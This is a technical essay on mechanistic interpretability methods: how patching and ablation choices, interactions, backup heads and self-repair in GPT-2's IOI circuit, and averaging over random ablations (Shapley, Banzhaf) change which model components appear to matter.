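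These comparisons treat the circuit as correct, but it was itself derived from ablations, including ablations of whole groups, and is known to be incomplete. The effects are also averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads the pure effect varies between pairs by more than its average size. But the two lists disagree regardless of whether the circuit is correct. The most important head in GPT-2 small is L9H9 according to one standard experiment and L8H6 according to the other.

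### AND and OR

In 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda used logic gates to explain why the two directions of patching, noising and denoising, disagree. In their terms, noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Suppose the output is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the four-run notation, an AND gate, which needs both components, has a denoising effect of 0, a noising effect of 1 and an interaction of +1. An OR gate, which needs only one of them, has a denoising effect of 1, a noising effect of 0 and an interaction of −1. The sign of the interaction therefore seems to show which kind of gate the components form, and the table above mostly fits this pattern. Induction heads have a positive interaction because they depend on other heads to use their signal, and name movers have a negative one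 because other heads can perform the same function.

But denoising also treats early and late components differently. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the pair and raises the score for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring the head isn't enough, since "Peace" is still missing.

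The large pure effect of L9H9 (+2.575) comes from restoring an activation taken from a run in which the induction and S-inhibition heads had already directed L9H9 to "Mary". A pure effect excludes the interaction with the bypass but includes all the earlier computation that produced the component's activation, so +2.575 does not measure what L9H9 could do by itself.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues refine the gate account by looking at the pure effect together with the interaction, which separates the IOI heads into three patterns:

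- Heads with a positive pure effect and a negative interaction matter less when the rest of the network is on the clean prompt. These are the name movers and most of the backups that resemble them.
- Heads with a pure effect near zero and a positive interaction matter only in the right context. These include the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads.
- Heads with a negative pure effect and a positive interaction do harm, but less of it in a clean run. These are the negative name movers.

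L4H11 and L10H7 both have positive interactions, so classifying heads by sign alone would make both parts of AND gates. L4H11 does depend on other heads before it can help. But L10H7 writes against the right name in both runs, lowering the logit difference by 1.614 in corrupted surroundings and by 1.249 in clean ones. Its interaction is positive only because it does less harm in clean surroundings, a pattern that no logic gate describes.

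A negative interaction also doesn't prove that a particular pair of heads is redundant, because the interaction is between one head and everything that bypasses it, taken together. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers as a group, three of the four name-mover-like backups mattered about as much as before, despite their negative interactions.

### What replaces the missing output

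The four-run decomposition requires the replacement to come from a corrupted prompt, as assumed so far. If the researcher instead replaces a head's output with zero or a mean, there is generally no prompt on which the head would produce that output, so there is no corrupted run to complete the table. The replacement still has an effect, but that effect can't be split into a pure effect and an interaction in this way.

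Each kind of replacement corresponds to a different counterfactual question:

| Replacement for the component's output | Question about the network |
|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean over a set of inputs | What happens if it always adds its average? |
| Its output on an unrelated input (resample ablation) | What happens if it responds to the wrong input? |
| Its output on a matched, altered prompt (noising) | What happens if it responds as though one thing about the input were different? |
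| The constant that does the least damage (optimal ablation) | How well can the network do when the component has no information about the input? |

Zero ablation can do a lot of damage even if a head responds to nothing in the prompt, because later layers may rely on a head that always writes roughly the same vector as they would on a fixed bias. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the head's output and removes only the variation. Heimersheim and Nanda call it "slightly more principled". However, the mean may not resemble any activation the head ever produces, just as the average of +1 and −1 is 0, which is neither value. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both methods take the model too far from activations that can actually occur.

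Using a real activation from another input avoids that problem but can introduce misleading information. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage a replacement can do. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that no input would produce. If an ablated name mover writes "Alice" instead of "Mary", the model has lost one piece of information and gained a wrong one. A researcher who wants to know how much the component contributed is normally interested only in deletion.

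Optimal ablation is their attempt to isolate it. They replace the component's output with a single constant a*, the same for every input in the task, chosen to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original's:

a* = the value of a that minimises the expected loss between the model with its component fixed at a and the intact model

There is no closed formula for a*, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. They also prove that no replacement that ignores the input can give a lower expected loss than a*. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the replacement is a. Zero and mean ablation each use one value of a, so their expected loss is g at that value. Resample ablation picks a at random, so its expected loss is an average of values of g. None of these can be lower than the minimum of g, which is the expected loss under optimal ablation.

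On IOI, the loss under optimal ablation for the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Li and Janson interpret the remaining loss under the other methods as spoofing. If they are right, most of what researchers had been measuring was damage done by the replacement. The ranking of components also depended on the method. Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with a reference ranking from matched corrupted prompts, compared with about 0.83 for resample and mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

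Li and Janson also argue that if the circuits people worked out by hand are roughly right, a search algorithm shouldn't be able to find far better circuits of the same size. When they ablated everything outside the circuit by the older methods, their algorithm found IOI circuits that were no larger than the manual one but had 84–85% less loss. With optimal ablation, the improvement was only 29%. This favours optimal ablation only if we already trust the manual circuit.

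There are good reasons not to treat the optimal figure as a component's true importance. Li and Janson define importance as the damage that remains when the component's output is replaced with the least damaging constant. By that definition, a head with a perfect backup has no importance, so even the best constant doesn't remove the interaction that hides L9H9's effect. The loss increases with any departure from the original predictions, so it doesn't distinguish a head that improves performance from one that worsens it. The best constant also depends on which other components are ablated, so researchers have to refit the constants for each set they ablate.

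The choice between zero and mean ablation can determine whether a component appears to matter. A 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, tested which attention head drives a learned feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing one head in the feature's layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, which made that head look like the source. Replacing the same head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%, and under mean ablation no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%. The experiment covered only one model and one layer, so the size of the reversal may be unusual.

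*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar problem with whole circuits. Under resample ablation, circuits extracted from one band of inputs worked slightly better on that band than on others in every model tested, which might suggest that the circuits were specialised. Under mean ablation the advantage wasn't statistically significant in any model, and under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper attributes the original advantage to the resampled activations. But the mean-ablation test is less decisive for the larger models, because mean ablation left the core shared by the circuits with almost no accuracy, and advantages measured against a baseline near zero are hard to interpret.

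Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, reduced performance on it by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Performance on general tasks fell by 1% with either method, and ablating five random heads reduced GSM8K performance by about 6%. This is decent evidence that those five heads matter for mathematics whether their outputs are replaced with zeros or means. It doesn't show that mean ablation would have picked the same five, because zero ablation was the standard method and mean ablation was a check.

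Even "zero the head" can refer to two different operations. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output in GPT-2 small. The layer has mixed its heads together by that point, so the slice contains contributions from every head. On a task of copying a repeated sequence of words, the effects of zeroing this slice had a correlation of 0.057 with the effects of correctly zeroing one head before the mixing, and the two methods' top-five lists shared no heads.

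In Huang's corrected results, the average effect of ablation was solid by the usual standards and reproducible, but it didn't identify the heads that do the copying in particular. Huang chose five heads on one half of the examples and tested them on the other. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for random heads, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (a correlation of 0.974). But four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and none is among the induction heads of the IOI circuit, although the task is a textbook case for induction. Ablating these heads also hurt performance on arithmetic problems, and in a larger rerun their extra effect on copying was no longer distinguishable from that of random heads (p = 0.274). Some of the effect may be general disruption from removing early heads or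 from setting their outputs to zero. Huang didn't run the mean-ablation check that might separate these.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that ablating a circuit built from whole components damages other tasks as much as the circuit's own, while ablating a circuit of individual neurons damages its own task far more than others. An ablation can show that the network needs a component without showing what the network uses it for.

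### Removing the interaction or reporting it

Denoising is the simplest way to isolate a component's own contribution, because it excludes the interaction by construction. But the interaction accounts for nearly all the effect of heads that work only in combination. Ranking by pure effects therefore drops the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads almost entirely, even though the S-inhibition heads depend on them to suppress the right name.

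Choosing a gentler corruption also reduces the interaction, but the measurement then covers less of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploratory work, because these raise the typically low sensitivity of denoising and reduce the typically high sensitivity of noising. The two should then agree more closely, since the curvature bound on the interaction is tighter when activations move less. Under symmetric token replacement, the interaction on IOI almost disappears. However, all four induction heads also drop out of the noising method's top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second under the other corruption, because the gentler corruption changes too little of what these heads respond to.

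The researcher can also patch a group of heads at once, so that the measured effect includes the interactions among them. The group still interacts with components outside it, as the whole IOI circuit did with the other 118 heads. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the only methods guaranteed to control for all interactions require a full search over combinations of components, which is infeasible for current models.

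They themselves recommend keeping the interaction and reporting it. They take this from epidemiology, where researchers study interactions for their own sake, for instance to find out whether an exposure is dangerous only in people with some other condition. In a network, a large interaction means that the component's effect depends on the context, and the signs of the interaction and the pure effect together can hint at the kind of dependence. In the IOI circuit, these hints mostly agree with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads by other means.

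I think reporting both numbers is clearly better than reporting one. It requires an extra patched run per component and prompt pair, and it would have prevented anyone from dismissing L9H6 as harmful or L5H5 as irrelevant. I'm less certain how much further the interpretation goes, because GPT-2's IOI circuit has unusually distinct groups of heads, and researchers knew their roles before anyone measured these interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that in a network without such clear divisions, an interaction may be a mixture of many small dependencies with no simple meaning. Even a large interaction for a single head doesn't show which other components are responsible for it.

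## Can a component with almost no average effect still matter?

A component with almost no average effect can still matter, and the simplest reason is redundancy. If two components can do the same job, ablating either one alone changes nothing, as with the two inputs of an OR gate, so a researcher who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. This can happen even if the second component starts doing the job only when the first is gone.

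### How a backup takes over within a run

Self-repair can happen within a single forward pass, without retraining or any mechanism that checks for damage. Ablating a head in layer 9 changes the residual stream that reaches layers 10 and 11, so the heads there can produce different outputs. Sometimes those changes happen to restore what the ablated head would have written.

Wang and colleagues found this in the IOI circuit in 2022. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Rushing and Nanda (2024) then identified two sources of self-repair that don't require a dedicated backup head. One is layer normalisation, which divides the stream by its spread before later components read it. If removing a head shrinks the spread by a fifth, the division makes every remaining contribution a quarter larger, even though no other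 component has changed what it writes. The other is anti-erasure. Some components normally cancel part of what earlier ones wrote, so they cancel less when an earlier component's contribution is removed.

Gong and colleagues measured the effect of self-repair on the IOI circuit by zeroing heads separately and together. The logit difference in the intact model was 2.57, and it fell by these amounts:

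| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The last row gives the factor of 1.9 mentioned in the first section. Gong and colleagues report that a random set of eleven heads is roughly additive, though they give no figures, so the factor isn't typical of sets that size.

The table also shows why both groups look unimportant. Ablating the backups has an effect of 0.30 while the name movers are on and 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28) once they are off. Ablating the name movers has an effect of 0.28 while the backups are on and 1.00 once they are off. Each group has a small effect only because the other is there, so ablating one group in an otherwise intact network measures its effect where that effect is smallest.

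The drop of 0.28 is the net result of much larger changes. In the intact model, the name movers directly add 2.52 to the logit difference, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads subtract 0.77. When the name movers are ablated, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups therefore offset 1.11 of the loss, and heads that nobody had labelled as backups offset 1.17. Some of that 1.17 probably comes from the negative name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of them, L10H7, switches from hurting the task to helping it when the name movers are ablated, with its noising effect going from −1.25 to +0.27.

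The takeover is also gradual. As Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the average damage from ablating one backup rose steadily from 0.047 to 0.104, while the damage from ablating a random head stayed close to zero. To check that the backups' response caused the repair, they ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond.

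### Finding a dormant backup

If a backup matters only when the primary components are gone, a researcher can look for it by ablating them first. Gong and colleagues call their version of this conditional co-ablation. For each candidate, they measure the effect of ablating it with the primary components on, measure it again with them ablated, and rank the candidates by the growth:

growth = E(effect with the primaries ablated) − E(effect with the primaries on)

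E measures how much the output changes. It is calculated for each prompt as the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, and then averaged over prompts. It therefore captures any change in the model's predictions, including changes that don't affect the logit difference. The subtraction removes candidates that matter equally in both conditions.

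Gong and colleagues also prove that some measurements on the intact model can't replace the second condition. Their proof uses a small imaginary network, which in simplified form computes

output = q + (1 − q)b

Here q is 1 when the primary component is on and 0 when it is ablated, and b is the activation of the backup, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1, but the output doesn't depend on it. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating either the backup or n changes nothing, and the gradient of the output is zero for both. Any score that uses only a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it must therefore give the backup and n the same value. If the primary is ablated, the backup keeps the output at 1. Ablating the backup as well lowers the output to 0, but ablating n still has no effect.

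They also prove that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all interactions that link it to the removed components, so there is no need to measure each interaction separately.

On the IOI task, with the three name movers as the primaries, the score separated the eight documented backups from the other 133 heads with an AUC of 0.941. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, and 0.5 is chance. Ranking by ordinary single-head ablation gave 0.603, and the best gradient-based ranking from the intact model gave 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so comparing effects with and without the name movers accounts for much of the improvement.

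Two checks rule out simpler explanations. When Gong and colleagues fixed the layer normalisation divisor at its intact value, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't produce the result. They also generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of effect on the whole output. Using these sets as the primaries gave an average AUC of 0.40, worse than chance.

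The method works less well outside this circuit. Across twelve tests in GPT-2 covering four mechanisms, the rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried was positive eleven times but averaged 0.123. Gong and colleagues also tried eight other models, using each model's four strongest induction heads as the primaries and selecting ten more heads to ablate with them. Their selections did more damage than random ones in every model, averaging 6.7 times as much. But the best gradient-based ranking from the intact model, which had done poorly on IOI, averaged 6.9 times as much damage as random selection.

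The proof is also limited to evidence about one component's activity and importance, and an intact model offers other kinds of evidence. Gong and colleagues recovered the IOI backups with an AUC of 0.93 by looking for heads whose outputs grow and shrink along with those of the name movers, and with an AUC of 0.96 by looking for heads that attend to the right name. Neither measurement requires ablation. But the second requires already knowing what a name mover does, and neither shows that a head would take over if the name movers failed.

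### Which heads take over?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the backups individually by noising, before and after ablating the name movers as a group. The middle column gives the behaviour that Wang and colleagues had observed:

| Head | Behaviour | Effect with name movers on | Effect with name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | +0.113 | +0.098 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | +0.110 | +0.127 |
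| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | +0.177 | +0.274 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John", writes negatively | +0.336 | +0.364 |
| L11H9 | Attends to both names equally | +0.045 | +0.111 |
| L10H2 | Attends to both names equally | +0.052 | +0.312 |
| L11H2 | Attends mostly to the first "John", writes towards "John" | −0.359 | +0.237 |

The first three heads hardly change. L10H2 and L11H2 account for about four-fifths of the total growth, and L11H2 reduced the model's preference for the right answer until the name movers were removed.

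The result for L9H0 follows largely from the head's position. Two of the name movers are in its own layer and the third is in the next one, so removing them doesn't change its input or output. Its effect could change only through what later layers do with that output. L9H0 is on the list because Wang and colleagues selected heads by their direct effect after removing the name movers, with a threshold of 2%. A head could pass this test even if its effect hadn't grown.

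The group averages are still compatible with the finding that the eight backups take over. In the data from Gong and colleagues, the average effect of ablating one backup rises from 0.046 to 0.102 when the name movers are removed. In the table above, it rises from 0.056 to 0.189. However, the average doesn't describe most of the eight heads well.

The choice of ablation method might explain the remaining disagreement. Gong and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, whereas patching from a corrupted prompt replaces the name movers' outputs with those from a different sentence. Later heads might respond differently to the replaced outputs than to zeros.

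The available evidence suggests that the ablation method isn't the main reason. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking after replacing activations with means, with activations from other IOI prompts and with random noise of matching mean and variance, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two methods on another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Mean-ablating the MLP in layer 1 reduced performance by 0.374, and mean-ablating the one in layer 2 reduced it by 0.517. Ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. With activations from corrupted prompts, this interaction was 0.194.

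The results seem more likely to differ because the two teams measured different things. The growth score includes changes anywhere in the model's predictions, and for each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the squared size of the effect lies in the direction that separates "Mary" from "John". A head such as L10H10 could therefore grow a lot by this score while its effect on the logit difference stayed the same. Settling the question would require measuring the three unchanged heads on the logit difference under both methods, which neither paper does.

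### Effects that cancel

An average effect can also be near zero because a component helps in some contexts and hurts in others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an example of this in GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell by 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads at once, but by 4.75 when they ablated only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Ablating all the heads also did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs.

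The reason is the reversal described in the first section. The 118 heads outside the circuit help by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and hurt by 1.08 when it is ablated, so their average effect is 0.18 if the two conditions are weighted equally. A researcher who saw only this average might dismiss heads that together move the output by more than a logit in either condition.

Unlike backups, components that work in sequence tend to have a joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects, because removing one leaves the other with less to contribute. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that supply their signal. In all 36 pairs, the joint effect was smaller than the sum, by up to 0.503.

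### Ablating every feature in a layer

GPT-2's attention heads are few enough to study individually. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines much smaller and more numerous components in Geneformer, a transformer whose tokens represent genes instead of words and which was trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. The components are features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns several thousand directions and rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few of them.

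The first experiment covered all 4,065 features that were active often enough in layer 5. Kendiukhov set each one to zero in 20 cells and recorded how the features in layers 6, 11 and 17 changed. A change counted as a link if it exceeded half a standard deviation and was consistent enough across cells. The median feature had 284 links out of roughly 13,800 possible. Only eight features had none, while 72 had more than 1,000 each.

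Almost every feature had some effect by this measure. But the experiment measured effects only on other features inside the network, and the number of links falls from about 695,000 in layer 6 to 256,000 in layer 17, so many of these features may still have almost no effect on the output. An earlier study by Kendiukhov traced only 30 features, chosen from those with the clearest biological meaning. That is not a reliable way to find well-connected features, because 8 of the 20 most connected ones in the full map have no known biological meaning.

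In a second experiment, Kendiukhov ablated features in combination. There were eight sets of three features, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11. Each of seven sets came from a single biological process, such as cell division, and the eighth combined two processes. For each set, Kendiukhov tested all seven ways to ablate one, two or three features on 200 cells and measured the change in features in layer 17. The measure of interaction was the size of the joint effect divided by the sum of the sizes of the separate effects.

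This ratio averaged 0.59 for the sets from a single process, compared with 0.74 for pairs of features in the earlier study. The joint effect was smaller than the sum for 94.1% of the 5,000 affected targets and larger for only seven. Ablating the third feature after the first two usually added little to the effect.

Kendiukhov takes this to mean that Geneformer is massively redundant and that none of the features tested depend on being active together. Neither claim follows from the numbers. The IOI name movers and their backups have a ratio of 1.9 by the same measure, because components that can replace each other cause little damage when ablated separately and a lot when ablated together. We would expect a ratio below 1 from components that depend on each other. It would be 0.5 for an AND gate with two inputs and 0.33 for one with three. Since each set contained related features from successive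 layers, the earlier ones may well feed the later ones.

The features may also overlap, which is closer to what Kendiukhov means by redundancy. Two features may carry much of the same information, or one ablation may push a target so low that it can't fall much further. The ratio would also be below 1 for perfectly additive effects of opposite sign, because it ignores signs when adding up the separate effects. The experiment does show that the separate effects overestimate the joint one for these features, and that dormant backups of the IOI kind are rare or absent among them. With eight hand-picked sets, it can't show whether such backups exist elsewhere in the model.

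### What a near-zero effect licenses

If ablating a component in an intact network has almost no average effect, then the network doesn't currently need that component on average, for prompts like those tested and with the replacement used. It may still need the component on individual prompts, since effects in opposite directions may cancel in the average. The component may also be doing something even if the network doesn't need it, as the name movers show.

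Knowing that removing a head on its own has little average effect is enough for someone who wants to delete only that head to save computation. It doesn't justify deleting several heads whose individual effects are small. The eleven name movers and backups have individual effects that average 0.06, but removing all of them halves the logit difference. Nor is it enough for someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model, because, as Gong and colleagues warn, the behaviour can continue by another route.

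Ablating components together is the natural next test, but it requires a guess about which components to start with. Conditional co-ablation needs a list of primary components. The list can be incomplete, and one name mover is enough to reach an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads makes the method less accurate, and adding four of them to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.74. In the IOI circuit, researchers knew which heads to remove because they had already worked out what the name movers do. Without that work, the primary component looks as unimportant as its backup, and a search based on single ablations gives no reason to start with either.

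## Does averaging over many combinations of ablated components help?

A backup head shows its effect only when the heads it replaces are off. A researcher who doesn't know which heads those are can switch off many components at random in each run, then compare the runs that had a given component with the runs that lacked it. Some runs will lack the heads that the backup replaces, so the backup's average effect will be nonzero. These averages predict the results of new combinations better than single ablations do, but a component's average can still be far from its effect in every run.

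### Two rows of DNABERT-2

In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied DNABERT-2, a transformer trained to fill in masked stretches of DNA sequence. They focused on rows of weights in its MLPs that produce unusually large activations. Each row computes one coordinate of an MLP's output. They ablated rows by setting their weights to zero and measured how much this raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) on 256 stretches of the human genome.

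Two rows in layer 9 hardly mattered separately, but ablating both was very damaging:

| Rise in loss | Row 294 on | Row 294 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Row 264 on | 0 | 0.0064 |
| Row 264 ablated | 0.0218 | 2.0400 |
| **Effect of ablating row 264** | **0.0218** | **2.0336** |

The interaction is 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = 2.0118. The two rows write to the residual stream in parallel, so neither takes the other's output as input. The interaction must therefore come from how the model later processes their outputs.

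Suppose a researcher ablates row 294 with probability q. The average effect of ablating row 264 is then

(1 − q) × 0.0218 + q × 2.0336 = 0.0218 + 2.0118q

At q = 0.5 the average effect is 1.03, but ablating row 264 always raises the loss by either 0.02 or 2.03. The average can fall anywhere between those two values, depending on the q the researcher chooses.

### How much each context counts

With more than two components, a researcher averaging one component's effect has to decide how much weight to give each state of the others. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, sets these weights using random orderings. All components start ablated and are switched on one by one in a random order. Component i's Shapley value is the change in output when i is switched on, averaged over all orderings. Component i is equally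 likely to be switched on at any position, so with n components, each possible number of others already on gets a weight of 1/n. The components' Shapley values add up to the difference in output between the intact network and the fully ablated one.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for the filters (neuron-like units) in image classifiers. When they removed the 30 filters with the highest values from Inception-v3, its accuracy on ImageNet photographs collapsed. Computing the values exactly would have required testing every combination of filters, so they sampled combinations instead, using an algorithm that concentrates its runs on finding the filters with the largest values.

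The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every combination of the other components the same weight, as if we tossed a fair coin to set each one on or off. Most combinations of many components have about half of them on, so the average mostly reflects those combinations. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, 60 to 83 of the other 143 are on in about 95% of combinations. An ordinary single ablation measures a head's effect with all 143 on. That combination gets a weight of 1/144 in the Shapley value and about 1 in 10⁴³ in the Banzhaf value.

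In 2024, Shah and colleagues fitted a regression to random ablations that always left at least 90% of components on, which kept them closer to the intact network. Regression is closely related to averaging. *Explaining by Removing* proves that if we fit a sum of separate effects to all on-off states by least squares, weighting every state equally, the coefficients are exactly the Banzhaf values. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses this fact to estimate the Banzhaf values from a sample of states.

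This regression has the form of Fisher's definition of an average effect. The on-off state of the network takes the place of the genome, the output takes the place of the trait, and the probability that a component is on takes the place of an allele's frequency. If the researcher ablates components independently, each coefficient equals the average excess, as it does for independent genes:

mean output with the component on − mean output with it ablated

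which is the component's effect averaged over the states of the others. So a Banzhaf value is Fisher's average effect in an artificial population where every component is on half the time. Other probabilities give the average effects of other populations.

Shah and colleagues switch off exactly the same number of components in every run, so their ablations aren't quite independent. With thousands of components, the correlation between any two is tiny. But because the number left on never varies, we could add 1 to every coefficient, lower the constant to match, and leave every prediction unchanged. The runs therefore determine only the differences between coefficients, and the fitting method has to set their common level by some convention. This doesn't affect the ranking, but the sign of a coefficient close to zero doesn't mean much.

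### Single, pairwise and higher-order terms

Written out, the sum of single, pairwise and higher-order terms from the first section shows how effects in the intact network relate to averages over backgrounds. Let D(S) be the change in output from ablating the set S. For three components,

D(ABC) = m(A) + m(B) + m(C) + m(AB) + m(AC) + m(BC) + m(ABC)

Each single term is the effect of ablating one component in the intact network, and each pair term is the pairwise interaction. The triple term is whatever remains:

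m(ABC) = D(ABC) − D(AB) − D(AC) − D(BC) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

This is a Möbius inversion, a general method for recovering the contributions of parts from measurements on wholes. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (Jansma, 2025) derives epistasis in genetics and synergy in game theory from the same theorem. It also shows that the interactions follow from how one divides the system, and that different divisions give different but equally valid accounts.

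All the terms above start from the intact network. To get from them to an average over backgrounds, suppose that the researcher ablates every other component independently with probability q. A pair term changes i's effect only when the other member of the pair is off, which has probability q. A triple term needs two other components to be off, which has probability q². So

average effect of i = m(i) + q × (sum of i's pair terms) + q² × (sum of i's triple terms) + …

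Suppose we average the effect of ablating component i over random combinations in which each other component is ablated independently with probability q. At q = 0, this average is the effect of ablating i in the intact network. At q = 1/2, it is the Banzhaf value, and averaging it over all q from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, which divides each interaction equally among the components involved. At any q above zero, the average includes part of every interaction that i takes part in, so a component can have a large average effect but no effect when the rest of the network is intact. Even a small q can make a difference because there are so many possible interactions. For a head in GPT-2 small, q = 0.05 means that about seven of the other 143 heads are ablated at a time.

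The Walsh-Hadamard form (also called the Fourier form) starts from the average over all states instead. Write z = +1 for an ablated component and z = −1 for one that is on. For the two rows of DNABERT-2, the rise in loss is

0.517 + 0.514z₁ + 0.506z₂ + 0.503z₁z₂

where z₁ stands for row 264 and z₂ for row 294. Each single coefficient is half of that row's average effect at q = 0.5. With each row off half the time, these terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the loss is the sum of the squared coefficients other than the constant: 0.264 + 0.256 + 0.253 = 0.773. The two single terms make up 67% of it.

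*SPEX* (2025), a method for finding interactions in language models, uses the Walsh-Hadamard form because each coefficient averages over outputs, which keeps small measurement errors small. The Möbius form can amplify these errors because a term for ten components adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, along with the error in each.

### The additive share depends on how often things are off

The figure of 67% is the additive share of the variance, but only for a population in which each row is off half the time. If each is off with probability p, and α₁ and α₂ are their average effects, then

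additive variance = p(1 − p)(α₁² + α₂²)

interaction variance = p²(1 − p)² × 2.0118²

At p = 0.1 the first is 0.0084 and the second is 0.0328, so the additive share is only 20%:

| Probability of ablating each row | Average effect of row 264 | Average effect of row 294 | Additive share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 95% |

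When ablations are rare, both rows are ablated in only 1% of runs, and the loss hardly changes in the rest. No sum of two separate effects can fit that pattern well. When ablations are common, both rows are ablated in most runs, and restoring either one removes most of the added loss, so separate effects account for almost everything except what happens when both are on. The network and the interaction are the same in all three lines of the table.

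The additive predictions can also be inaccurate even when the additive fit accounts for a fairly high share of the variance. At p = 0.5, the best additive fit predicts that the loss changes by −0.50 with both rows on, 0.52 with only row 264 ablated, 0.51 with only row 294 ablated and 1.54 with both ablated. The true changes are 0, 0.02, 0.01 and 2.04, so the fit is off by about half a unit in every state. It still accounts for two-thirds of the variance, as the additive fit did for the invented pair of genes that need each other.

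### Predicting combinations that nobody has run

Tzanakakis and colleagues also tested how well additive models do on a larger set of rows. They chose ten high-activation rows of DNABERT-2, measured the loss under 118 combinations of ablations, and fitted four models of increasing flexibility. They used 78 combinations for fitting, 20 for tuning and 20 to test the predictions, and then repeated the analysis with 100 other ways of dividing up the same 118. The table gives the median R² on the held-out combinations, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting their mean:

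| Model | Rows halved | Rows fully ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ten single effects | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| The same sum, rescaled by one fitted factor | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| One fitted coefficient per row | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Coefficients for rows and for all 45 pairs | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Adding up effects measured in the intact network was worse than useless. The third model is also additive, but its coefficients come from runs with several rows turned off, and it explains more than half the variance. This result is the best argument for averaging over combinations. The model still has no interaction terms, but its averaged coefficients reflect enough of the interactions to predict other combinations of the same kind.

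The pairwise model beat the additive one in all 100 divisions. Its largest pair coefficient was for rows 264 and 294, even though the 118 combinations didn't include the direct measurement of that pair. Under full ablation it left about a quarter of the variance unexplained, which may be because three or more rows interact together, or because it is hard to fit 55 coefficients to 78 combinations. These ten rows come from one model and were selected for extreme activations, so interactions among ordinary rows could well be weaker.

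Shah and colleagues ran a similar test with far more components. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, they ablated random sets of 1,136 filters. The regression's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions from ablating one filter at a time. Squaring these correlations gives roughly 42% and 12% of the variance explained. Some of the variance the regression leaves unexplained must be due to estimation error, because 100,000 runs provide little more than four per coefficient. In a smaller classifier, the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the tests ablated 15% of filters instead of the 10% used for fitting.

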